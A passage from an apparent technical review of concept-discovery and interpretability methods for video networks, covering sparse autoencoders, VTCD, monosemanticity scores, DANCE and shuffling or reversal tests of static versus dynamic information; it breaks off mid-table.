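Each row of $D$ is one dictionary entry. The rows of $C$ are 32,000 k-means centres that represent the full dataset, and each row of $W$ has non-negative weights that sum to one. The relaxed version, which also allows a small correction $\Lambda$, reached a stability of 0.927 and explained 89% of the variance, almost as much as TopK.

The constraint also helped in a test with known answers, in which Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and checked whether each kind of object got its own feature. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal version and 81% for TopK. Part of the gain in stability may be less meaningful, because the entries of the archetypal dictionary are more alike, and any two dictionaries whose entries share a common direction match somewhat better by default. The archetypal dictionary's stable rank, a rough count of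 the directions it uses substantially, was 5.9, compared with 141.6 for TopK.

Nobody appears to have applied the archetypal constraint to video features. The video researchers repeated some training runs from three random starts and found standard deviations of at most 0.3 points for probe accuracy and 0.005 for explained variance. But two dictionaries with quite different entries can score the same. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee the same useful features in every run. A "falling object" feature found in one dictionary may therefore be absent from the next, which matters for any claim that the network itself has such a concept.

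### Other ways to divide up the activations

Like sparse autoencoders, the older methods of principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA) are alternatives to clustering. *Temporal-SAE-VideoMAE*, a public collection of models and data for testing whether features capture temporal content, includes versions of both fitted to VideoMAE. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Neither method has a cut-off, so small changes can't make an entry disappear. But every token has a value on every direction, which makes it harder to say which concepts are present.

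At the other extreme, *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) gives each token one of only eight codes. Liu ran 48 Kinetics clips from five action classes through V-JEPA 2 without changing the network. A small trained layer reduced each of the 75,264 tokens from 1,024 numbers to 256 and scaled the result to length one. A procedure much like k-means then assigned each token to the nearest code, and the most frequent code in a clip became the clip's code.

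Only five of the eight codes remained in use, and code 5 was the most common in every class. Almost all archery clips had code 5, as did about 90% of bowling clips and about 70% of marching clips. Of the other marching clips, about 20% of the class had code 4 and 10% had code 3. Liu concludes that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions in largely the same way, with gradual differences between them. Because marching differed from archery more than bowling did, Liu also suggests that the network is especially sensitive to how movement unfolds over time.

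The dataset is too small to support the second conclusion. With about ten clips per class, marching and archery differ by only three clips, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Liu reports far smaller p-values but acknowledges that the calculation treats tokens from the same clip as independent. The classes also differ in appearance, since marching clips tend to show rows of people, often in uniform, and archery clips tend to show a person with a bow. A code could therefore separate them from a single frame. Liu accepts that the classes differ in more than movement and proposes follow-up experiments with synthetic or robot-made videos that change one property at a time.

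No test has shown that the codes stay continuous between frames, either. Liu ran the same clips through the system 20 times and got the same codes each time, but notes that this was certain because the system contains no randomness. Since each token gets only one code, a token near the border between two codes could switch codes with every frame, like the cup in the earlier example.

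## Checking discovered concepts against human judgement

Someone has to name each cluster, dictionary entry or code by looking at the clips that activate it, and can pick the wrong name. Researchers have used four kinds of check, and each measures something different.

| Check | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Overlap with known regions | Whether a concept covers the same part of a video as a particular object |
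| Agreement with human labels | Whether the clips that activate a concept share an action or a caption |
| Automatic similarity scores | Whether those clips resemble one another according to a separate network |
| Studies with participants | Whether people find a concept coherent, like an explanation or can use it to predict the model |

The results can disagree. A concept that outlines every cup perfectly will match the action labels poorly, because people push, drop and fill cups.

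### Overlap with known outlines

Nobody knows in advance which concepts a network should contain, so researchers usually have no correct outline to compare a discovered concept with. The tracker TCOW is an exception. It learned to outline targets, occluders (objects that hide the target) and containers, so its layers probably represent all three, and its simulated videos come with exact masks for each.

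Kowal and colleagues looked for the VTCD concepts that best matched these masks. The table gives the average overlap in percent, measured the same way as for Rosetta concepts.

| Regions | Target | Occluders | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best concepts from random crops | 3.0 | 31.5 | 43.3 |
| Best VTCD concepts | 19.2 | 69.7 | 73.8 |
| TCOW's final output | 36.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 |

In the reported results, VTCD reaches 94% of the supervised model's performance for containers and 91% for occluders, but only 52% for the target, the object TCOW has to track.

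The target may score lower partly because it is smaller. If patches are 16 pixels wide, a square object 24 pixels wide can fit inside a block of two by two patches, and a concept covering that block would score 56%. An object 96 pixels wide inside a block of seven by seven would score 73%. The target is also often hidden, so outlining it requires information from other frames. Occluders and containers, which score best, need less temporal information because they are mostly visible and a network could outline them from how they look.

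### Following objects in real videos

Kowal and colleagues also used DAVIS'16, a benchmark of real videos with human-drawn masks of the main object in every frame. They ran VTCD on the training videos and noted which attention heads produced the concepts closest to the masks. For each new video, they used only those heads and picked the concept that best matched the mask of the first frame. They then checked whether the concept stayed on the object in the remaining frames.

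| Model | VTCD alone | Refined with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, self-supervised | 45.0 | 68.1 |
| VideoMAE, supervised | 43.1 | 66.6 |
| InternVideo | 45.8 | 68.0 |

Human masks thus help to choose both the heads and the concept. This is legitimate for a benchmark that supplies the first mask, but the scores show only that a suitable concept exists, not that anyone could have found it without the mask.

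The refined scores also depend on SAM, a separate model that outlines objects in images. For each frame, Kowal and colleagues gave SAM a box around the concept's region and some points near its centre, and SAM drew a more precise outline. The extra 22 to 24 points come from SAM, although the concept still had to be in roughly the right place.

InternVideo, which was trained mainly on still images, scored highest without SAM, so following a visible object evidently doesn't require much training on movement. VTCD might follow objects nearly as well with features from DINOv2. Kowal and colleagues didn't include an image model in this comparison, so it's hard to tell how much of the tracking comes from the video networks.

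### Do the clips share an action?

Concepts without a clear outline can also be checked against action labels. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026), the source of the video dictionaries described above, measures a feature's "action purity" by taking the eight SSv2 clips that activate it most and counting how many have the most common action label among them. Averaged over the top 50 features, action purity was 1.36 out of 8 for the standard autoencoder, 1.60 with the temporal loss and 1.74 with the raster loss. The purest feature scored 3 with the standard autoencoder and 4 with the raster loss.

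These scores are low. The minimum is 1, because any clip shares a label with itself. Eight clips drawn at random from 174 equally common actions would score about 1.15 on average. Most of the features don't stand for a single SSv2 action.

Features with low action purity may still represent something other than a single action label. One of them responds to flat surfaces in clips of holding, pushing, pouring and dropping. A perfect detector of flat surfaces would have low action purity, and so would a perfect detector of falling, because SSv2 has separate labels for dropping something into, behind and in front of something.

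In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) used a more forgiving measure for photographs of living things. For each pair of images among a feature's top 16, they found the smallest biological group that contains both species, then averaged these groups' depths in the taxonomy. In a nested Matryoshka dictionary, the average depth was 3.33 for the broadest level and 4.06 for the most detailed one, although it dipped to 2.92 at the second level. With a similar tree of SSv2 actions that put every kind of dropping on one branch, a feature that responds to falling would get partial credit.

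### Finding clips from words

Dokme and Vishwanath also tested whether sparse features make it easier to find clips from a text query. Their queries were SSv2 action templates such as "Pushing [something] from left to right", which the image-text model CLIP turned into vectors of 512 numbers. The researchers used 80% of the clips to train a linear map from a clip's features to its template's vector, and then searched the remaining clips. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the top result was correct.

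| Features | Numbers per clip | DINOv2 | VideoMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 768 | 4.6 | 13.4 |
| Rebuilt from the sparse code | 768 | 5.4 | 15.2 |
| Standard sparse code | 6,144 | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Best code with a contrastive loss | 6,144 | 13.1 | 25.1 |

The sparse code almost triples the score for DINOv2. Because this code has eight times as many numbers as the raw features, Dokme and Vishwanath included a control, the rebuilt features, which are the same size as the raw ones. The rebuilt features also beat the raw features, and the two researchers conclude that sparse decomposition itself improves the match between video and text.

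However, the rebuilt features account for only 0.8 of the 8.4 points gained on DINOv2 and 1.8 of the 12.2 points gained on VideoMAE. The rest of the gain appears only with the longer code, which gives the linear map many more weights to fit. A random expansion to 6,144 entries with the same cut-off would be a better control. That expansion could also score quite well, because freezing the dictionary at random values barely changed the action probe's accuracy.

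Dokme and Vishwanath suggest that retrieval improves because each feature holds a single concept that corresponds neatly to words. The experiment doesn't test this, because the map combines all the features. The gain on DINOv2 can't come from motion features, since DINOv2 has none.

Pach and colleagues showed with images that individual features can be checked. They attached a sparse autoencoder to the image encoder of LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures. They then gave LLaVA a plain white image, raised one feature to a high value and asked for a one-word description. Over 1,000 features, the average CLIP similarity between the answer and the images that normally activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names averaged 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283. The same test on video could cast doubt on a feature's name, for example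 if raising a supposed "falling" feature led a system to describe an object in mid-air but never a fall.

### Concepts that people name in advance

Researchers can also name the concepts first and then look for each one in the network. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, did this with Video-TCAV, which they demonstrated on the Kinetics class "playing tennis". The method relies on concept activation vectors, the directions that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced for images and that Ji and colleagues used to score supervoxels.

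Saha and colleagues studied three concepts in tennis videos: a person playing tennis, a racket and a ball. They used an object detector to crop these from videos and checked the crops by hand. For a static concept, they repeated one crop until it filled a video. For a moving concept, they followed the same object from frame to frame. They then trained linear classifiers to separate each concept from the others in the activations of Video Swin Transformer, using 25 to 30 videos per concept. They scored the resulting vectors on 30 tennis videos in the same way as Ji and colleagues.

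The static concepts were hard to tell apart from random ones, especially in the early layers. The moving concepts stood out more clearly in deeper layers, and a direct comparison in the last layer favoured only the moving version. Saha and colleagues conclude that concepts that change over time explain the prediction better than static ones.

This comparison doesn't directly test motion against appearance, because the two versions differ in more than motion. The tracked crop also changes in lighting, background, viewpoint and apparent size, while the frozen image doesn't change. The classifier could therefore learn to separate frozen videos from ordinary ones. All the tennis videos are ordinary, so a step from frozen towards ordinary might raise the network's score for tennis whether or not it represents the swing of a racket.

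Tracking also removes some of the motion. Saha and colleagues centred the object in the crop, so a ball flying across the court stays near the middle of its concept video. Shuffling the frames of the tracked crops would give a fairer comparison, because it would keep all the frames and change only their order.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that concept activation vectors can also be entangled with one another and inconsistent across layers. Entanglement matters here because a crop of a tennis player often includes the racket, and inconsistency matters because the main result is a trend across layers. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) criticises research on concept-based methods more generally for neglecting the choice of example data and concepts. Saha and colleagues tested one action in one network and call their results preliminary.

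### A similarity score in place of people

A sparse autoencoder can have thousands of features, too many for people to inspect one by one. Pach and colleagues therefore introduced a monosemanticity score, which estimates whether a feature responds to a single concept. It measures how similar the images that activate the feature are, according to a separate image encoder, and gives more weight to images that activate it strongly:

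$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} a_n a_m}.$$

Here $a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the encoder's vectors for images $n$ and $m$.

For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on two pictures of cups, 0.5 on a picture of a dog and 0 on everything else. The cups have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and each cup has a similarity of 0.2 to the dog. The pair of cups has a weight of 1 and each cup-dog pair has a weight of 0.5, so the score is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5.

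The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. With thousands of images, that would give almost every selective feature a score near zero, yet the paper reports scores up to 1.00. Pach and colleagues describe the score in words as a weighted average, and the formula above follows that description.

To check the score against human judgement, the researchers showed people two sets of 16 images and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Each set contained the images that most activated one feature. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions from 71 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56%, barely better than guessing, when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% for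 the largest differences.

The score is therefore useful for detecting large differences between features, at least on still images. But it depends heavily on the encoder used to measure similarity. Individual neurons in the original network scored about 0.01 on average with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with CLIP, which gives most pairs of images a higher similarity.

This caused a problem when Dokme and Vishwanath applied the score to video. They first measured similarity in each model's own space. VideoMAE's features scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37, which would make VideoMAE's seem far easier to interpret. When they measured similarity with CLIP instead, both models' features scored about 0.68.

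This is probably because VideoMAE gives almost all clips similar vectors. If two random clips have a similarity of 0.96, even a feature that responds to clips at random will score 0.96. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that scores in a model's own space can support comparisons within that model but not between models.

Subtracting a baseline would make these scores easier to interpret. In one of Pach and colleagues' experiments, the average sparse feature scored 0.23 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.62 with CLIP. Rescaling both so that the original neurons score 0 and a perfect feature scores 1 gives 0.22 and 0.27. The 0.68 for video needs a similar baseline, because SSv2 is full of hands and tables, and CLIP's embeddings of two random clips may already be quite similar.

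Even with a baseline, the score could mislead anyone looking for motion concepts. CLIP compares images, so it has little basis for recognising that two clips show the same movement. A feature for anything moving right might respond to a cup, a dog and a toy car, and it would get a low score because they look different, while a feature for red cups would get a high score. Selecting features by this score would therefore tend to favour static ones. Pach and colleagues' participants judged still images, so their study doesn't establish that the score matches human judgements of movement.

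### Explanations that people prefer

DANCE, which Lee and colleagues presented at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, represents motion concepts as short sequences of stick figures, which are meant to make the motion recognisable to people. *PCBEAR* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already used human poses as concepts for recognising actions.

Lee and colleagues take the pose sequences from short clips around key frames. They use the language model GPT-4o to generate the object and scene concepts, and a model that relates video to text to estimate how well each concept fits each training video.

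The concept layer and the new classifier are both linear. If $x$ is the video network's description of a video,

$$z = W_C\,x, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(W_A\,z).$$

The vector $z$ holds the concept activations, and $\hat y$ holds the action probabilities. A concept's contribution to an action is its activation times its weight in $W_A$. For one video of a bench press, the largest contributions came from the motions "lowering" and "lifting" and the object "bench". DANCE was more accurate than an ordinary classifier on the same network by 1.4 and 0.3 percentage points on two datasets, and less accurate by 0.9 and 2.8 points on two others.

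Lee and colleagues compared DANCE with VTCD and with two classifiers, one using concepts written by GPT-4o and the other using concepts from a list of expert-defined attributes. Participants saw a video with an explanation from DANCE and one from an alternative, and rated on a five-point scale which explanation better helped them understand the prediction. In each comparison, more than 70% of responses favoured DANCE.

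They also tested the motion concepts alone. Participants saw a concept next to six clips that strongly activated it and rated how well it matched the movement in them. The pose concepts averaged 4.3 out of 5, the expert-defined ones 3.4 and those from GPT-4o 2.3. The main paper doesn't give the number of participants, so the margin of error is unclear, but the difference between 4.3 and 2.3 is large.

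The ratings are good evidence that people find it easier to match a moving stick figure to an action than to match a phrase to one. The comparison with VTCD is harder to interpret. DANCE shows named objects and recognisable poses, whereas VTCD highlights regions without naming them, so people may prefer DANCE simply because it is easier to read. The two methods also explain different models, and participants cannot tell whether either explanation is correct.

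The separation of motion from context may also be less complete than it looks. The pose labels contain no background, but the layer that predicts them uses $x$, which describes the whole video. If nearly every clip with a certain arm swing shows a tennis court, the layer can predict the swing from the court. Raters would still see a stick figure swinging its arm next to clips of people swinging their arms, and would rate the match highly.

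One result suggests that the pose concepts don't depend entirely on the background. On a version of the UCF-101 action dataset with altered backgrounds, DANCE often failed to recognise volleyball spikes, although a relevant motion concept was active. The classifier had given that concept a weight of zero. Raising the weight to 1 corrected 98 predictions and caused only one new error. This is also better evidence of the explanations' usefulness than the ratings are, because the researchers used an explanation to find and fix a fault.

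### Predicting what the model will do

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) proposes a stricter test of whether people understand a model. Some participants study examples of the model's predictions together with explanations, while others study the same examples without them. Both groups then predict the model's output on new examples. The usefulness of the explanations is

$$\text{Usefulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}.$$

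If people predict 60% of the outputs correctly without explanations and 75% with them, the usefulness is 1.25. The correct answer is whatever the model predicts, even when the model is wrong, so knowing tennis or volleyball well isn't enough. Participants don't see explanations during the test, because an explanation can reveal the answer. For example, anyone who reads "lifting" and "bench" can guess that DANCE predicted a bench press without having learned how it will classify the next video.

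Lee and colleagues measured which explanations people preferred and how well concepts fitted the clips. People can like an explanation without getting better at predicting the model's behaviour, so the study can't show whether DANCE would improve those predictions. Similarly, the odd-one-out test of ACE showed that the images in a concept belong together, but participants didn't have to predict anything about the classifier.

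*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios, using methods that highlight the important parts of an image rather than methods that find concepts. How much a method helped people understand the model varied widely between scenarios. Success with one kind of video may therefore not carry over to another, such as from the whole-body actions used for DANCE to SSv2's close-ups of hands and objects.

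A prediction test could also check the name of a single motion concept. Researchers could show people the clips that activate it most, then ask which will activate it more, a new clip of a cup sliding right across the left half of a table or one of a motionless cup near the right edge. Anyone who had named the concept "moving right" would choose the sliding cup, and would be wrong if the concept responded to position instead.

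## Altering videos to separate motion from appearance

Researchers can also test what a feature responds to by changing either the motion or the appearance in a clip, keeping the other the same, and checking which parts of the model still respond in the same way. If a red cup slides to the right, recolouring it blue should affect a colour feature, and playing the clip backwards should affect a feature for rightward motion. It is hard to change one without also changing the other.

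### Pairs that share movement or frames

Kowal and colleagues applied this idea to the inner layers of video networks in the 2022 study that defined static and dynamic information. They made two kinds of pairs from real clips. For a dynamic pair, a program redrew the same clip in two artistic styles, which changed the colour, brightness and texture but kept the movement. For a static pair, they took two copies of a clip in the same style and shuffled the frames of one.

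They run both clips through the network and average each unit over the whole clip, so every clip gives one number per unit. A unit is one channel of a layer, such as one of the 768 coordinates of a VideoMAE token. For unit $i$ and pairs of type $F$ (static or dynamic), they compute the correlation

$$s_F^i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(z_1^F(i),\, z_2^F(i)\big)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(z_1^F(i)\big)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(z_2^F(i)\big)}},$$

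where $z_1^F(i)$ and $z_2^F(i)$ are the unit's values for the first and second clip of each pair, and the covariance and variances run over all pairs of that type.

Suppose a unit measures redness and has the values 1, 2 and 5 for three clips. Shuffling the frames doesn't change how red a clip is, so the values stay the same and the static correlation is 1. Restyling the clips might change the values to 3, 1 and 2, which gives a dynamic correlation of −0.24.

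### Shares for a layer and labels for units

To describe a whole layer of $N$ units, Kowal and colleagues combine the correlations into one score for each type of pair and convert the scores into shares:

$$S_F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_F^i, \qquad N_F = N\,\frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{S_{\text{identical}}}} .$$

The third type of pair, "identical", compares each clip with itself and always scores 1. This requires $S_F$ to be an average over the units, but the printed formula is a sum that omits the factor $1/N$.

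If a layer has a static score of 0.8 and a dynamic score of 0.3, the exponentials are 2.23 for static, 1.35 for dynamic and 2.72 for the identical pairs. Dividing each by their sum makes the layer about 35% static and 21% dynamic, with about 43% assigned to the identical pairs.

Kowal and colleagues call $N_F$ the number of units that encode a factor, but it isn't a literal count. A layer with a static score of 1 and a dynamic score of 0 is still rated 15.5% dynamic. If both scores are 0, the static and dynamic shares are each 21%. The percentages are useful for comparing networks, but a 21% dynamic share doesn't mean that a fifth of the units encode motion. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) discusses similar problems with ratio-based measures of bias in image models.

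The unit-wise version does count units. It gives each one a label according to whether its two correlations exceed 0.5:

| | Dynamic correlation above 0.5 | Dynamic correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Static correlation above 0.5** | Joint | Static |
| **Static correlation below 0.5** | Dynamic | Residual |

### What the networks of 2022 encoded

Kowal and colleagues applied the method to 3D ConvNets, two transformers (TimeSformer and MViT), and SlowFast, all trained on Kinetics-400. SlowFast has one branch for a few widely spaced frames and another for many closely spaced ones. In the final layer, every single-branch network was biased toward static information except FastOnly, which is SlowFast's fast branch trained alone. Most of the 3D ConvNets had about the same dynamic share as C2D, a network whose filters cover only one frame at a time.

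In the two transformers, the dynamic share rose until about halfway through the layers, then levelled off and fell slightly. Their final layers contained mainly static and joint units. In a follow-up to the first study, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) suggest that attention mixes static and dynamic information and may prevent specialised dynamic units from forming. They also found that most networks reached their final balance between the two in the first half of training.

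The dynamic share also depended on the training data. For SlowOnly, the slow branch trained alone, it was 28.2% after training on SSv2, 23.1% after Diving48 and 21.4% after Kinetics. Diving48 consists of competitive dives that differ by as little as one rotation, and its creators had tried to avoid static clues, so Kowal and colleagues were surprised that its figure was only slightly higher than that for Kinetics. They recommended SSv2 for testing whether a network captures dynamics.

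The follow-up gives a lower figure for SSv2, 23.6%, and leaves the other two unchanged. Since identical pairs always score 1, the formula can be inverted to recover the average correlations from the shares:

| SlowOnly trained on | Dynamic share | Static share | Dynamic correlation | Static correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | 21.4% | 38.4% | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Diving48 | 23.1% | 34.0% | 0.38 | 0.77 |
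| SSv2, first study | 28.2% | 30.7% | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| SSv2, follow-up | 23.6% | 32.6% | 0.38 | 0.70 |

With the follow-up's figures, the dynamic correlation is almost the same for all three datasets. SSv2 gets the highest dynamic share only because shuffling disturbs its network more. The test videos also change with the training data. Kowal and colleagues tested the SSv2 and Diving48 networks on restyled clips from those same datasets, but tested the Kinetics network on clips from ActivityNet.

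### Training on shuffled frames

A second experiment supports recommending SSv2 without relying on these shares. Kowal and colleagues trained and tested SlowOnly and FastOnly on shuffled frames and compared their accuracy with that of normally trained versions. The networks did fairly well on shuffled Kinetics and Diving48 clips but lost much more accuracy on SSv2.

These networks learned from shuffled clips, so their drop in performance can't simply be due to unfamiliar input. The experiment measures how much of a dataset a network can solve without frame order, but a network trained normally on the same dataset may still use that order.

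*MamBOA* (2026) illustrates this difference on Diving48. It introduces a newer video network that divides each dive into clips of 32 frames. When the researchers shuffled the clips but kept the frames inside each one in order, accuracy fell from 86.24% to 72.30%. The network therefore uses the order of the clips, even though SlowOnly could learn a good deal from shuffled dives, whose frames still show every pose the diver takes. Assran and colleagues still use Diving48 as a motion benchmark for V-JEPA 2, along with SSv2 and a dataset of hand gestures.

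### Training networks to rely less on static information

In the follow-up, Kowal and colleagues used their measure to change what a network learns. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Their version, StaticDropout, switches off static units more often:

1. Shuffle the frames of a training clip and run both versions through the network.
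2. Compute the static correlation $s_i$ of each unit in the last layer before the classifier.
3. Choose units to switch off with probabilities $p_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_k e^{s_k}$.
4. Repeat the measurement every 30 training steps, and finish with a short period of training without dropout.

The preference for static units is mild, but it changed the units considerably. A unit with a correlation of 1 is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a correlation of 0. The table shows a 3D ConvNet's accuracy and percentage of dynamic units on SSv2 and on SomethingElse, a version of SSv2 in which each action involves different objects in training and testing.

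| Training | SSv2 accuracy | SSv2 dynamic units | SomethingElse accuracy | SomethingElse dynamic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 54.18 | 10.7 | 49.43 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary dropout | 54.55 | 18.2 | 49.79 | 17.5 |
| StaticDropout, 10% of units | 55.19 | 56.9 | 50.38 | 34.2 |
| StaticDropout, 30% | 54.55 | 53.6 | 51.16 | 45.1 |
| StaticDropout, 50% | 54.01 | 80.0 | 50.06 | 51.4 |

On SSv2, the share of dynamic units rose from 18.2% to 56.9%, but accuracy rose by only 0.64 points. At 80% dynamic units, accuracy was slightly below that of the network without dropout. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a network needs a balance of both kinds of information. Alternatively, many of the new "dynamic" units may not represent useful motion. The training penalises units that stay the same under shuffling, and the label "dynamic" depends partly on the same property, so some of the increase results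 from this overlap.

The networks trained with StaticDropout were also worse at classifying shuffled clips, which shows that they depended more on frame order. The gain on SomethingElse was larger, at 1.37 points over ordinary dropout, and came mainly from rare classes. This fits the idea that the network relied less on familiar objects.

*Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) takes a similar approach. It uses a second, deliberately biased stream that receives shuffled frames or copies of a single frame, and separates the main stream's features from those the biased stream learns.

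Reducing static bias can also lower a model's accuracy. *Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (Adhikari, 2026) added extra training objectives to a small version of V-JEPA. In the main comparison, 10 of 14 variants lost more than 5 points on ImageNet-100, a test of recognising objects in still images. One objective, which predicts how the network's representation changes over time, raised accuracy on one motion benchmark, SSv2, by 5.0 points but lowered it on another, Diving48, by 1.7. Reserving half of the channels for appearance and half for change, with extra weight on the hardest parts of a clip, raised accuracy by 5.9 points on ImageNet-100 and 3.2 on SSv2 and lowered it by only 0.3 on Diving48. These results come from single training runs of weak models, which reached at most 13.4% accuracy on SSv2.

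### What else restyling changes or keeps

Restyling a video preserves some static information along with the movement. A cup redrawn in blue brushstrokes, for example, keeps its outline and position. The dynamic correlation can therefore be high in a network that represents no motion, which may be why C2D scored about as well as most of the 3D ConvNets. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that shape affects both measures, because seeing an object move also reveals its outline.

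Restyling can also add flicker, because a program that redraws each frame separately changes the brushstrokes from one frame to the next. Kowal and colleagues chose a program designed for video, which reduces flicker, but some may remain, and it counts as dynamic information under their definition. If two styles flicker differently, the clips in a dynamic pair no longer have the same dynamics, and the measure underestimates how well the network encodes them. If the flicker follows the same pattern in both styles, the network may respond to it in both clips, which would make the measure too high. Restyling a clip made of one repeated frame would be a simple check, because any change the network detects there must come from the restyling.

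Shape remains a problem even when more of the appearance is removed. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) reduced people to silhouettes to test whether networks can recognise them by how they move. Networks given silhouettes detected individual styles of movement more reliably than networks given the full picture, where appearance was an easier clue. But a single frame was enough to identify people to some extent, because pose is visible without movement.

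### Shuffling creates motion as well as removing it

Suppose a cup moves one position to the right in each of eight frames. Shuffling the frames makes the cup jump back and forth, moving an average of three positions between consecutive frames instead of one. The shuffled clip therefore contains a lot of motion, most of it faster than in the original.

This can lead to wrong labels. Imagine a unit that measures how fast things move, whatever their direction. Shuffling would roughly triple its value for every steadily moving object, but a correlation ignores such a common factor. Clips with fast objects would still have the highest values, so the unit would have a high static correlation. A unit that measures direction behaves differently, because the net movement in a shuffled clip is as likely to be leftward as rightward. In idealised form, the test would label units as follows:

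| What the unit measures | After restyling | After shuffling | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Changes | Stays the same | Static |
| Outline | Stays the same | Stays the same | Joint |
| Speed | Stays the same | Rises by a similar factor in every clip | Joint |
| Direction | Stays the same | Becomes unrelated | Dynamic |

The joint units in TimeSformer and MViT could therefore include detectors of shape and detectors of speed, and the method can't tell which.

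In models like VideoMAE, whose tokens each cover two frames, shuffling can also put two distant moments into the same token, which would rarely happen in an ordinary video. *ORDO* (2026) examined this by shuffling pairs of frames while keeping each pair intact. In the video language models it tested, which answer questions about clips, accuracy was only 1.4 to 1.5 points higher than with complete shuffling, so most of the loss of accuracy came from changing the order of the pairs.

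*ORDO* also shows how much the effect depends on training. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered ordinary models' accuracy on TOMATO, a test of temporal reasoning, by about 9 points. Models trained on questions whose answers depend on frame order lost 24 to 30 points, which brought their accuracy close to that of the ordinary models.

A small drop can also mean that the task doesn't require frame order. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that shuffling the frames raised the score of one language model, Qwen3-VL, from 0.551 to 0.554. The paper takes this as definitive evidence that the model treats a video as an unordered bag of frames. That may be true for this task, but one frame of a smiling face often shows the emotion, so the result doesn't establish how the model processes other videos. The scores of two networks without a language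 model fell far more on the same task, so frame order does contain some useful information about emotions. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* similarly concludes that the benchmark and the type of probe affect how much a probe's success depends on time more than the model's training objective does.

### Playing clips backwards

Reversing a clip keeps every frame and the distance between neighbouring frames, so it avoids the jumps that shuffling creates. It also gives a definite prediction, because the reversed clip should look like the opposite action.

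Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, trained classifiers on four frozen video models and then tested them on reversed SSv2 clips. They scored each model with

$$\text{DSCS} = r_{\text{sem}} \times (1 - \cos_{\text{rev}}),$$

where $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the share of changed predictions that switched to an opposite action, and $\cos_{\text{rev}}$ is the cosine similarity between the representations of the original and reversed clips. The V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2, the successor of VideoMAE, and 9 times as high as VideoPrism, which also learned from text. Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that V-JEPA has learned the direction of time as a causal concept.

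This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. $r_{\text{sem}}$ only considers predictions that changed, so a model that changed one prediction in a thousand could still get a perfect value. More importantly, a classifier can tell opposite actions apart without any feature for motion by using the order of static frame descriptions, as Bagad and Zisserman's classifier did with DINOv2.

Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the result to V-JEPA's training, in which they say the model predicts future patches from earlier ones. But *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes the hidden regions as tubes that run through time. Such tubes would hide the same places in earlier and later frames, so filling them in would not by itself teach the model to predict later frames from earlier ones.

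### Do all clips change in the same way?

Kim and colleagues asked a more specific question about newer encoders, the networks that turn a clip into tokens. They took 1,200 SSv2 clips and made a reversed, a half-speed and a mirrored version of each. After matching up the token positions, they split the tokens $z$ of the original and $z_T$ of the altered clip into a shared part $c$ and a change $d$:

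$$c = \tfrac12(z + z_T), \qquad d = \tfrac12(z - z_T), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[y\,d] \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert d \rVert^2} .$$

The sign $y$ is +1 or −1 and accounts for the direction of the change, for example whether an object originally moved left or right. The consistency $\kappa$ is 1 if every clip's tokens change by the same vector. It is 0.5 if two clips change by $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and 0 if they change by $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. Random changes would give a $\kappa$ of about 0.001 in this experiment.

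Kim and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell original clips from their altered versions. The table shows $\kappa$ for each of the three changes, then the accuracy of the corresponding probes in percent (guessing would give 50%). ViCLIP learned to match videos with text, while SigLIP learned to match images with text and processes each video frame separately.

| Encoder | Reversal $\kappa$ | Speed $\kappa$ | Mirror $\kappa$ | Time direction | Speed | Motion direction |
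|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | – | 0.0016 | 0.0014 | 65.3 | 73.5 | 97.4 |
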